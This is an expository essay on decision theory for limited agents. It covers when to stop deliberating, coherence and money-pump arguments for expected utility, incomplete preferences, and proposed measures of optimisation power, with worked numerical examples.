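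Horvitz and Breese deal with this by including the time spent calculating when to stop in the total. For the doctor whose decision loses 0.1 in value per unit of delay, always thinking for 2 units gives a net value of 0.665, compared with 0.670 for the best stopping time. Calculating the best stopping time is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.05 units.

Calculating when to stop thinking is worth more if decisions differ. Suppose delay reduces the value of a decision by 0.01 per unit of time in half of the doctor's cases and by 0.5 in the other half. The best fixed habit is to think for 1.37 units every time, which gives an average net value of 0.40. Choosing the best stopping time for each case would give 0.55, before subtracting the value lost while calculating it. The doctor should do the calculation if it takes less than about 0.6 units, and otherwise follow the habit.

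Making that comparison in each case would start the regress again. Russell and Subramanian answer that a designer can make it beforehand. The designer treats the habit and the calculation as two programs and compares how well they do on average, counting all the time each spends thinking at any level. The agent then runs the better program without having to justify it. That program may think for too long or too little on a particular occasion and still be the best one for the machine.

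The designer's time is limited too, and this definition doesn't explain how to find the best program. But a program can be worth a lot of thought if the agent will use it for thousands of decisions. The definition also holds even if nobody finds the best program, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

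An agent without a designer has to begin with some procedure that it hasn't shown to be best. Simon's satisficer can do this because it doesn't need to estimate the value of searching further. It does need an aspiration level, which Simon lets rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He allowed that this adjustment could be more or less rational, so he stopped the regress by settling for a workable rule without claiming it was the best.

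### Resource-rational analysis

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use similar ideas to study how people think. In their resource-rational analysis, a researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations she could use, and the time and effort they take. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the highest expected utility after a deduction for that time and effort, and compares it with what people do. A shortcut that causes predictable mistakes may be the best strategy if avoiding them would take too much effort.

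Critics object that a researcher who can adjust the costs can make any behaviour look optimal. In the doctor's stopping problem, if quality is 1 − e^(−t), stopping after 1 unit of time is optimal when the cost of time is 0.37 per unit, and stopping after 4 units is optimal when it is 0.018. Every stopping time is optimal for some cost, so finding a cost that fits the doctor's choice is no evidence that she chose well.

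The theory can make a testable prediction if the researcher fixes the cost before looking at the behaviour to be explained. Suppose someone stops after 2.3 units, which implies a cost of 0.1. If she then faces a problem on which thinking improves her answer half as fast, so that quality is 1 − e^(−0.5t), she should stop after 3.2 units. If she stops after 2.3 again, the implied cost is 0.16. The researcher could say that the second problem was more tiring, but would need independent evidence.

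Online chess allows a better test, because players have limited time and researchers can estimate how much it hurts them to lose some of it. In over 12 million games, players spent more time on positions where further computation was more useful, and this relationship was stronger among better players. A simple model that used the estimated harm from losing time reproduced the general pattern. This is evidence that people think longer when thinking is more valuable, though they could do that and still think for too long or too little on nearly every move.

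## From efficient allocation to consistent utilities

A hospital administrator who saves as many people as he can with a flexible budget will act as if he had a price per life. Several writers on artificial agents have drawn a much broader conclusion, that any agent that wastes nothing must act as if it maximised expected utility. They call their arguments for this "coherence arguments". If these arguments work, an agent should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions because it will otherwise lose things it wants.

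The argument assumes that an agent wants several things and prefers more of each. It also assumes that the agent never makes a dominated choice, meaning one where an available alternative gives at least as much of everything and more of something. These premises are supposed to show that the agent's choices fit some fixed set of relative values, which are its utilities. Applying the same reasoning to uncertain outcomes is supposed to show that the agent also weights them by probabilities.

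### Alice's fruit trades

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

If an orange is always worth the same number of apples to her, the first trade makes sense only if that number is at least 4, and the second only if it is at most 2. A taste for variety wouldn't explain the trades either. If each trade gave her a basket of fruit that she ranked higher, she would have to rank 5 apples and 1 orange above 8 apples and 1 orange, but she prefers more apples.

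Refusing a trade can be wasteful too. Suppose Alice starts again with 8 apples and 1 orange, buys an orange for 4 apples, and later refuses to buy another for 2 apples. She ends with 4 apples and 2 oranges. If she had refused the first offer and accepted the second, she would have 6 apples and 2 oranges. Her choices were a mistake only if she knew the second offer was coming. Otherwise, she may just have been unlucky.

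Yudkowsky claims that if no relative values fit Alice's trades, she could have traded differently and ended with more fruit, but this isn't always true. Suppose she has 4 apples and 4 oranges, and can accept one of two offers, but not both. One gives her 6 oranges for her 4 apples, and the other gives her 6 apples for her 4 oranges. She can therefore end with 10 oranges, 10 apples, or 4 of each. Refusing both offers isn't wasteful, because accepting either would leave her with none of one fruit. Yet no fixed relative values fit her refusals. Refusing the first offer implies that an apple is worth at least one and a half oranges, while refusing the second implies that an orange is worth at least one and a half apples.

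She may simply like variety. If her utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges, the options are worth 0, 16 and 0. She then has a utility function, but not one that gives an apple a constant value in oranges. If she could accept both offers, one after the other, she would end with 6 of each fruit, and refusing them would be wasteful.

### The supporting hyperplane theorem

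The condition missing from Yudkowsky's claim is convexity. A set of results is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two results in it. The supporting hyperplane theorem states that if C is a convex set and x* is a point on its boundary, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ w₁x₁* + … + wₙxₙ* for every x in C

With two goods, this means that we can draw a straight line through x* that has all of C on one side.

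To apply this to an agent that wastes nothing, let C be the set of results it can achieve, and let x* be one that no other result in C dominates. Add to C every point that has no more of any good than some achievable result, including points with negative amounts. The larger set is still convex, and x* is on its boundary, because otherwise the agent could have had slightly more of everything. So for some weights, x* has the highest weighted total in the larger set. None of these weights can be negative, because ever smaller amounts of that good would then raise the total without limit. The agent's choice therefore gives the highest total in C for some non-negative weights.

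Some of the weights may be zero. For example, if the agent can have any amounts x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1, nothing dominates (1, 0), but that point gives the highest weighted total only if y has zero weight, because giving up a tiny amount of x near that point gains far more y. If the agent has finitely many options and can have any weighted average of them, every undominated choice maximises a total whose weights are all positive. Conversely, a choice that maximises a total with positive weights is never dominated, whether or not the set of options is convex.

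Alice's three options don't form a convex set. With positive weights a for apples and b for oranges, (0, 10) scores 10b, (10, 0) scores 10a, and (4, 4) scores 4a + 4b. The first two scores average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them is always higher than the score of (4, 4). No positive weights make (4, 4) the best option, even though neither of the others dominates it.

If Alice tosses a coin to decide which offer to accept, she will have 5 apples and 5 oranges on average. If we count averages as results, the set of results becomes convex, and (5, 5) dominates (4, 4). The theorem then no longer justifies her refusal, and she seems to be wasting fruit after all.

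But the coin will leave her with 10 of one fruit and none of the other. If her utility is the product of the two numbers, the toss is worth nothing to her and she should keep what she has. Judging the toss by its average amounts assumes that she values each fruit at a constant rate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The average would matter if she had the same choice every week and could store fruit. She could then alternate between the offers and get an average of 5 of each per week, so taking 4 of each would be a waste.

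### Weighting uncertain outcomes

Coherence arguments for probability conclude that an agent's weights for the possible outcomes must sum to one if it is to avoid accepting certain losses or refusing certain gains. Suppose Alice values each additional apple equally and gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. She would give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the coin must land heads or tails, she has exchanged an apple for 0.8 apples. If her weights instead summed to 0.9, she would refuse to exchange an apple for a certain 1.1 apples, because she would value them at only 0.99.

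Similar arguments connect the weights for different events. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any of these tickets, each of which pays $1 if it wins:

- for $0.60, a ticket that wins if it rains
- for $0.70, a ticket that wins if it rains and the train is late, with a refund if it doesn't rain
- for $0.20, a ticket that wins if it rains and the train is late, with no refund

The last ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A customer who sells the bookmaker ten of each of the other tickets and buys ten of this one gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late.

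Philosophers call this a Dutch book. The argument assumes that the bookmaker will buy and sell at the same prices, which Yudkowsky concedes is a bad idea in practice. It also applies only to the bookmaker's beliefs, so someone with consistent probabilities may still lack consistent utilities.

Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox to argue for weighting utilities by probabilities. In his version, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She plays a game in which she gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to B, because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another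 penny to move it back to A, because she now prefers the certain $1 million, so she has paid two pennies and the switch is where it started.

She will lose both pennies only if she doesn't look ahead. If she realises that she would move the switch back, she can leave it at A from the start. If she can stick to a plan, she can move it to B and leave it there. A good argument against her preferences therefore needs assumptions about how she makes plans, as well as about what she prefers.

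### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, and that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several states the world is in. A policy d specifies what the agent does after each observation it might make. Let R(s, d) be the expected utility of policy d in state s. Wald worked with losses, but the result is the same with utilities.

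Suppose there are m possible states, the agent can choose among policies at random, and the set of results it can achieve is bounded and includes its own boundary. This last condition rules out cases in which every policy has a better one. According to the theorem, any policy that no other policy dominates must maximise

π₁R(s₁, d) + … + πₘR(sₘ, d)

for some non-negative weights π₁, …, πₘ that sum to one. If a policy doesn't maximise such a total for any weights, another policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Conversely, if a policy maximises the total for weights that are all positive, no policy dominates it.

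The proof uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, with states in place of fruits. Suppose (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0) now give the utilities of three policies in rain and in sunshine. If the probability of sunshine is p, the first policy is worth 10p and the third is worth 10(1 − p). One of these is always at least 5, so the middle policy, which is worth 4, is never the best. A coin toss between the other two has an expected utility of 5 in either state, so it dominates the middle policy. We can average the numbers here because they are already utilities. The coin toss works like the one Raiffa recommended to people choosing between Ellsberg's urns.

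The theorem needs further conditions if there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent must estimate a quantity that could be any real number. It has one measurement, with a normally distributed error of known variance, and its penalty is the square of its mistake. No other policy dominates the policy of using the measurement as the estimate, but this policy is not the best one for any probability distribution over the quantity. It is only the limit of a sequence of policies that are each best for some distribution.

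Even in the finite case, Wald's theorem gives weights for the states but takes the agent's utilities as given. If we measure results in money, the weights also need not be the agent's beliefs. Someone who would give up at most £2 in sunshine to gain £1 in rain may think that rain is twice as likely as sunshine, or that the two are equally likely but money is twice as useful to her when it rains.

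### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems cited in coherence arguments shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's similar theorem link expected utility to conditions on preferences, not to dominated choices. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only beliefs. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

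One reply is that every theorem has assumptions, and informal summaries often leave some of them out. On this view, a theorem that assumes completeness can still support a coherence argument, because completeness is a reasonable assumption. This reply may settle whether such theorems deserve the name "coherence theorems", but it doesn't explain why an agent that wastes nothing should have complete preferences.

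Having incomplete preferences is different from being indifferent. Suppose Alice prefers five apples to four, but has no preference between five apples and five oranges. If she were indifferent between those two, she would prefer five oranges to four apples. But if she finds apples and oranges hard to compare, she may have no preference between four apples and five oranges either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap. If she has to choose, she will take one or the other, but that doesn't show that she is indifferent. According to van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, examples of this kind need not be a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

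Gustafsson argues that such gaps are irrational because they leave Alice open to a money pump, a series of offers that takes something from her for nothing. He begins with a pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang described. Alice has five apples. She can swap them for five oranges, then swap the oranges for four apples. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends with four apples when she could have kept five.

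She doesn't have to make both swaps, though, as Gustafsson acknowledges. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up five apples for the oranges, she will refuse to swap the oranges for four apples.

Thornley also argues that if Alice knows which offers are coming and plans ahead, this rule never makes her act against her preferences. It could do so only by excluding an option B, because she likes it less than an option A she turned down earlier, and leaving her with an option C that she likes less than B. But she would have known that every option at that stage was worse than A, and would have chosen A when she could.

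A simpler rule would be to swap only for something she prefers to what she has. This would protect her five apples but could make her miss a gain. If the second offer were six apples for the oranges, she would have no oranges to trade, because she would have refused to swap her five apples for them.

Gustafsson also holds that ending with four apples is irrational, and that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. Otherwise, Alice would not have done anything wrong at any point. He adds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still get. When she has the oranges, she can no longer keep the five apples, so taking four apples isn't irrational. The mistake must be the first swap. Alice is therefore required to keep her five apples if swapping them leads to a choice between five oranges and four apples. Gustafsson uses this requirement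 to construct another pump, in which she has to go along with the exploitation at every step.

The main disagreement is over whether Alice may consider the options she has turned down. Gustafsson thinks that those options give her no reason to refuse the four apples once she has the oranges. But his requirement also prevents her from swapping the apples for the oranges and keeping the oranges, which would leave her no worse off by her own preferences. Thornley adds that his question is what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires. An agent that remembers the options it has turned down can follow Thornley's rule whether or not Gustafsson is right about rationality. This seems a good reply to the claim that such agents must end up with complete preferences.

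A money pump works better against circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers mushroom pizza to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then accepts free swaps for onion and then mushroom, and is back where she started with one penny less. She could avoid this by looking ahead, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump designed to work on people who look ahead.

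In a pump of this kind, she might get three offers in turn, ending as soon as she accepts one. The first is to keep her mushroom slice and pay a penny, the second is to swap it for onion, and the third is to swap it for pineapple. If she refuses all three, she keeps her slice for free. She knows she would accept the third offer, because she prefers pineapple to mushroom. She would therefore accept the second, because she prefers onion to pineapple. But she prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so she accepts the first offer and pays for the slice she already has. To avoid the loss, she would have to act against one of her preferences, whereas Alice can avoid her loss without doing so.

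Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. For continuity, *Money-Pump Arguments* claims only something close to a money pump.

Thornley's rule does bring an agent's behaviour closer to that of one with complete preferences. Once Alice has given up five apples for five oranges, she acts as if she preferred the oranges to four apples. She may have to turn down a great many options before every gap in her preferences closes, and the result depends on the order of the offers. Closing all the gaps in advance would take a lot of thought, and doing it carelessly could give her circular preferences.

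A group can also avoid waste without having a single utility function. If two people share a basket of fruit and accept only swaps that leave neither worse off, they will refuse many swaps and also the reverse of those swaps. Economists have shown that even an idealised market, where no gains from trade remain, need not act like one person with a utility function.

### Resources as a yardstick

Another reply to Thornley is that we can work out an agent's preferences from how it spends its resources. If it pays to move from Y to X, we can infer that it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same situation with more money left, it has wasted money. This is true even if it doesn't value money for its own sake, as long as it could have exchanged the money for something it wants. By this standard, the person who pays a penny for her own slice of pizza has made a mistake, whatever else she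 cares about.

This lets us use coherence arguments to draw definite conclusions about real agents, most of which have limited money, energy or time. But we still have to decide what counts as a resource and assume that the agent doesn't care how it uses it. Alice's rule also passes the test, because she never ends up with fewer apples than she could have kept unless she gets oranges in return. The yardstick therefore reveals a preference only where she is willing to give up resources to satisfy it.

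A purchase can also look like waste. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't fallen for a money pump, because she wanted to visit Paris. We can call a round trip wasteful only if we assume that nothing on the way mattered to the agent.

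### The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that we therefore can't infer anything about what an agent will do from its coherence. As Grace explains his argument, a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Alice's trades also maximise a utility function if she values making exactly those trades in that order.

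The earlier result that no utility function fits Alice's trades applies only to utility functions that depend solely on the fruit she has and rise with each kind. If utility can depend on her whole history, every series of trades fits some utility function, so knowing that she maximises utility doesn't help us predict her next trade. Shah concludes that coherence arguments alone can't show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, such as by gathering resources and acting in similar ways across different situations.

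Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but gives two reasons why coherence still matters. First, pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. Second, an agent may have inconsistent preferences even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Suppose an artificial assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the original. An observer could say that the assistant likes accepting offers. But if it actually wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Grace compares this with two parked cars, one with a couple happily sitting together and the other with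 a couple who can't agree on where to go. The second car is more likely to drive off, once the couple have settled their argument.

The pressure could come from the agent correcting itself, from designers or selection processes that favour success, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects it to lead towards ordinary goals. If a creature is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a particular sequence of trades. Once it has settled, it will waste fewer balls on trades that cancel out and pursue its goals more effectively.

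She offers this as a guess and says we don't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to become more coherent. A creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to change, although a designer who values them equally every day might change it. It isn't obvious that the arguments apply to a creature with no preferences at all.

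Grace convincingly answers the claim that coherence makes no difference to behaviour, but her reply works only where inconsistency makes the agent lose something. Preferential gaps cause no losses for an agent that follows Thornley's rule, so avoiding waste gives it no reason to close them. The creatures in Grace's examples also already want ordinary things such as money or coloured balls. Pressure towards coherence may make them pursue these things more consistently, but it doesn't explain why they want them.

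### What the argument assumes about the objective

To say that Alice wasted three apples, we have to know that she wanted apples. If she was trying to get rid of them, her trades were a success. We also have to know that she wanted the same things throughout. If she disliked apples in the morning and liked them by the afternoon, each trade could have been right when she made it. So before we can identify any waste, we have to specify what counts in an outcome and whether more or less of it is better.

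If the objective is wealth and there is no uncertainty, this is easy to supply. Any two sums of money are comparable, more is better, and avoiding waste means ending with as much as possible. There is nothing to trade off, so the argument doesn't determine how much each further pound is worth.

Uncertainty doesn't settle this either. In a single bet on the 60% coin, no stake on heads dominates any other, so avoiding dominated choices gives the bettor no reason to prefer staking 20% of her money to staking 10% or all of it. She could learn more from Wald's theorem, but only after deciding how much utility each level of wealth gives her.

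Someone who wants only to survive the year already has a utility function, which assigns 1 to survival and 0 to death. If she can randomise among her options and the other conditions of Wald's theorem hold, any undominated policy maximises a weighted average of her chances of survival in the different states of the world. These weights can serve as the probabilities she needs to rank her policies, but the argument doesn't determine which probabilities are correct.

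## Measuring how strongly something optimises

An agent can avoid all waste and still achieve very little, perhaps because it has few resources. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to compare how much agents achieve, even when they want different things. An outcome counts as highly optimised if an outcome at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, would have been very unlikely by default.

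### Counting in bits

Suppose a saver can put her £10,000 in any of eight accounts, which will gain £0, £100, £200 and so on up to £700. By default, the money is equally likely to go into any of them. She chooses the account that gains £600.

To find her score, we rank the outcomes and add up the default probabilities of those at least as good as hers. Two of the eight qualify, with a combined probability of 1/4. We then take the negative logarithm to base two, which gives 2 bits. The general formula for the optimisation power of an outcome x is

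OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the default distribution. Each extra bit means that such a good outcome was half as likely by default. A one-in-a-million outcome therefore scores about 20 bits, as Yudkowsky noted in an earlier post, also called *Optimization*. His example there is a Toyota Corolla, which is highly optimised without being optimal. Better cars are possible, but nearly all the ways of arranging its atoms wouldn't make a car at all.

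For a binary objective such as survival, the score for success depends only on the default chance of success. Someone who lives through the year scores 1 bit if that chance was 50% and 0.03 bits if it was 98%, whatever she did. If she dies, she scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as death.

For wealth, the score depends only on rank, not on the size of the gain. The £600 account scores 2 bits whether the best account gains £601 or £7,000.

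### Choosing the default

The choice of default can greatly change the score. Suppose someone with diabetes has a 5% chance of surviving the year without treatment and a 98% chance with ordinary care. If she lives, her survival scores 4.3 bits relative to doing nothing, but only 0.03 bits relative to ordinary care. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to use what seems obvious to them as the default, so they may not be impressed by a solution that a chimpanzee would struggle to find.

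*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures of this kind. One reader commented that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default probability of getting one should be higher in Berkeley. But to assign those probabilities, we must already know what makes some things harder to get than others, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

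The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the default is a world without buttons, pressing the first scores far more bits than pressing the second, even though it is no harder. If the default is pressing one of the two buttons at random, the first scores 1 bit and the second scores none.

Another reader objected that someone who fully understood an optimiser would never be surprised by what it achieved, so it would seem to have no optimisation power. The reply was that the default describes what we would expect without an optimiser. We can know that a chess program will win and still ask how often random moves would have won.

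Without a default distribution, we could count outcomes, but the count depends on how we divide them up. If the outcomes are "alive" and "dead", survival scores 1 bit. If we divide death into death from heart disease, infection and accident, survival scores 2 bits. Amounts of money raise a similar problem. Suppose final wealth can be anything from £1,000 to £100,000, and someone ends with £50,000. She scores 0.99 bits if every pound in the range counts equally, but 2.7 bits if every doubling counts equally.

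The outcomes also have to leave out details that the agent doesn't care about. Yudkowsky describes a switch that will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch was equally likely to be in either position, forcing it into the safe one scores 1 bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to create at least as much disorder somewhere else, perhaps as waste heat. The agent makes a net gain only because it cares about the switch and not about the heat.

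### Luck and unknown goals

A person who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores about 20 bits for wealth, even if buying the ticket was a bad bet. We can reduce the role of luck by averaging a policy's score over its possible outcomes, but an average above zero doesn't show that anyone was optimising. For example, the saver would average 1.09 bits if she chose one of her eight accounts at random.

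Yudkowsky also suggests ranking plans instead of outcomes. A plan scores highly if few possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Buying the lottery ticket then scores badly, because nearly any other use of the money has a higher expected utility. But we may underestimate an agent that knows more than we do, because its plans will look worse to us than they are. If its results keep turning out better than we expected, that is a sign we are underestimating it.

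A high score for an outcome isn't always evidence of an optimiser. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader supposed that any optimiser in a certain situation would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores exactly 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance by default. Whether an outcome is evidence of an optimiser depends on how likely that particular outcome is with an optimiser and without one.

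We also have to know what the agent wants, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits for an agent that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes that we attribute a goal to something only if this shortens our description of what happens. For a typical sequence, describing the goal takes as long as listing the tosses, so we gain nothing. "It wants heads" would be a short description of 30 heads, but "it always lands heads" does just as well without mentioning a goal. Goals are most useful when we can predict the result but not the steps, as when we expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

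### Measures that use utilities

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that one solution could be thousands of bits harder to find than another but only slightly better. One reply is that the problem may leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, an agent can get that far with 1 bit, and another hundred bits can add at most the last 1%. This is a good defence of the bit score as a measure of rarity, but we may still want to know how much value an agent has gained.

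Suppose utility rises by one for each £100 the saver gains, and the best account pays £7,000 instead of £700. Choosing at random would then gain her £1,137.50 on average. If she chooses the £600 account, she gets less utility than she would expect from choosing at random, but she still scores 2 bits.

Averaging the scores in effect uses the bits as a utility function. With the original eight accounts, an even chance of the best or the worst averages 1.5 bits, while the third best for certain scores 1.42. Someone who maximised her average score would therefore give up a certain £500 for an even chance of £700 or nothing, regardless of how much she valued each amount.

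*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore looks for a measure that uses the agent's own utilities. One proposal replaces the share of default probability with the share of default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

Here p is the default distribution, u is utility and w is the worst outcome. For the £600 account, the share is (6 + 7)/28, which gives 1.11 bits. If the best account paid £7,000 instead, the score would fall to 0.26 bits. The measure therefore depends on the size of gains, but not on the unit or zero of utility.

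The measure has serious faults, though. Survival always scores zero, even if its default chance was one in a million, because all the expected utility above the worst outcome comes from surviving. The second best of three outcomes also always scores zero, even though the post used utilities so that this outcome would score more when it is nearly as good as the best.

The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Under the post's own formula, adding a terrible outcome with zero probability raises the score, although the post says it can make the score arbitrarily low. As the added outcome gets worse, the score for the £600 account approaches 2 bits, which is also its score on Yudkowsky's measure. The post's objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

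Another proposal uses John Wentworth's result that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising a description length. We assign each outcome the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y, and imagine a code that describes x in −log₂ q(x) bits. Better outcomes then have shorter descriptions. The £600 account takes 1.99 bits to describe, while an account chosen at random takes 4.49 on average, so her choice saves 2.5 bits. This is exactly how much it raises her expected utility, from 3.5 to 6. It is sensitive to the size of gains, but if we measured utility in units of £50, the same choice would save 5 bits. The number of bits therefore depends on an arbitrary unit.

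According to the post, Alex Altair ran into a related problem when he tried to define optimisation by the rate at which utility changes. Measuring the increase as a proportion removes the dependence on the unit, but the result depends on where zero is set. A rise from 3.5 to 6 is an increase of 71%, but if we add 10 to every utility, the same rise is only 19%.

These attempts run into trouble for a general reason. Suppose a policy's score is an average of scores for its outcomes, and one policy scores higher than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the scores for outcomes are just utilities with some choice of unit and zero. We could set the default average to 0 and the best outcome to 1, which would give the £600 account 0.71. But certain survival would then score 1 whether the default chance was 1% or 98%, so the score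 would no longer measure how unlikely success was.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that isn't an average over outcomes. It is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high as the policy's. One version is

OP = min Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)), over distributions q with E_q[u] ≥ E_a[u]

where E_a[u] is the policy's expected utility. Garrabrant's suggestion swaps p and q in the sum, which makes the score infinite for any policy that guarantees the best outcome when the default doesn't. In the version above, guaranteed survival scores 1 bit if the default chance was 50%, as on Yudkowsky's measure. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% scores 0.53 bits, whether or not the agent survives.

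The table compares the four measures, using utilities of 0 for death and 1 for survival.

| Measure | £600 account, best pays £700 | £600 account, best pays £7,000 | Certain survival, default chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's rank measure | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of expected utility | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Description length saved | 2.5 | −5.4 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change in probabilities | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

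Garrabrant's approach handles luck and the size of gains best, and it doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility. In the version above, impossible outcomes don't affect it either. But it still needs a default distribution, so the objection about tacos still applies.

### Flint's target sets

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without a utility function. In an optimising system, part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. It can start from any point in a much larger set of configurations, called the basin of attraction. Flint treats the thing that optimises and the thing it acts on as a single system.

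A program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is a simple example. Suppose it minimises (x² − 2)² by moving x downhill by a tenth of the slope at each step. Starting from 1, its guesses are 1.4, 1.422, 1.409 and so on, approaching 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, the next guesses are 0.907, 1.334 and 1.452, and it still ends up at 1.414. If someone changes the guess to −1, it goes to −1.414 instead, so the target of 1.414 has a limited basin.

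Flint's definition excludes the lottery winner, because a small change to the draw would have left her with nothing. If the target is being alive, someone who would recover from many different illnesses and injuries qualifies much more easily. Applying the definition requires knowing what would have happened from other starting points, whereas Yudkowsky's measure needs only the actual outcome and a default distribution.

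Flint's definition still needs a way to measure size, since the target set has to be small. We can enlarge the basin of almost any process by adding irrelevant variables that it always resets to zero. Whether gas spreading through a room is an optimising system also depends on how we measure size, because nearly all arrangements of the gas are spread out.

A target set is a poor fit for wealth, because an agent that always prefers more money may have no set of final configurations to settle into. We could instead ask whether its wealth keeps rising despite disturbances. That requires an ordering of outcomes, but not yet a utility function.

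Altair argues that optimisation needs only such an ordering, while agents need utilities because they choose actions with uncertain results. In the umbrella example, the same ordering with different utilities led to opposite choices. We can therefore call a process an optimiser without knowing how it would choose between gambles. But with more than two outcomes, we can't always tell from the ordering alone which gamble would better serve its objective.

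### Dividing by resources

None of these scores accounts for the resources the agent used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. If a rich patient buys a treatment that saves her from a disease with a 1% default chance of survival, she scores 6.6 bits, even though she may have done nothing except pay for it.

Yudkowsky had already proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Without that division, natural selection would look more intelligent than human engineers because it has had billions of years and far more experiments. He thinks engineers could far surpass it with the same time and number of experiments. A reader of his earlier post pointed out that if time and computation are unlimited, the best algorithm is usually to try every possible solution.

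One reply, made in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, is that the outcome already reflects limited resources. A machine that will be destroyed in a year scores nothing if it is still working through the possibilities when the year ends. But the score then measures the program together with its hardware and the time available, so the same program may score higher on a faster machine.

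Hanson also objected to the division itself, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky agreed that dividing this way was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably much better designed.

Dividing bits of optimisation by the resources used can give a misleading picture of how good a method is. Hitting a 40-bit target at random takes about a trillion tries on average, and hitting an 80-bit target takes about a trillion times as many. A mind that can go from the first target to the second by only doubling its resources has a much better method than random search. Someone who keeps the best of 1,000 random tries scores about 11 bits on average, and someone who keeps the best of a million scores about 21. Both use the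 same method, but the second gets about 1/500 as many bits per try.

Hanson preferred a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs and features, so we could see how much another unit of each input would add. Yudkowsky replied that this also involves division, but of the extra output by the extra resource. However, a production function can show diminishing returns, which a single ratio can't.

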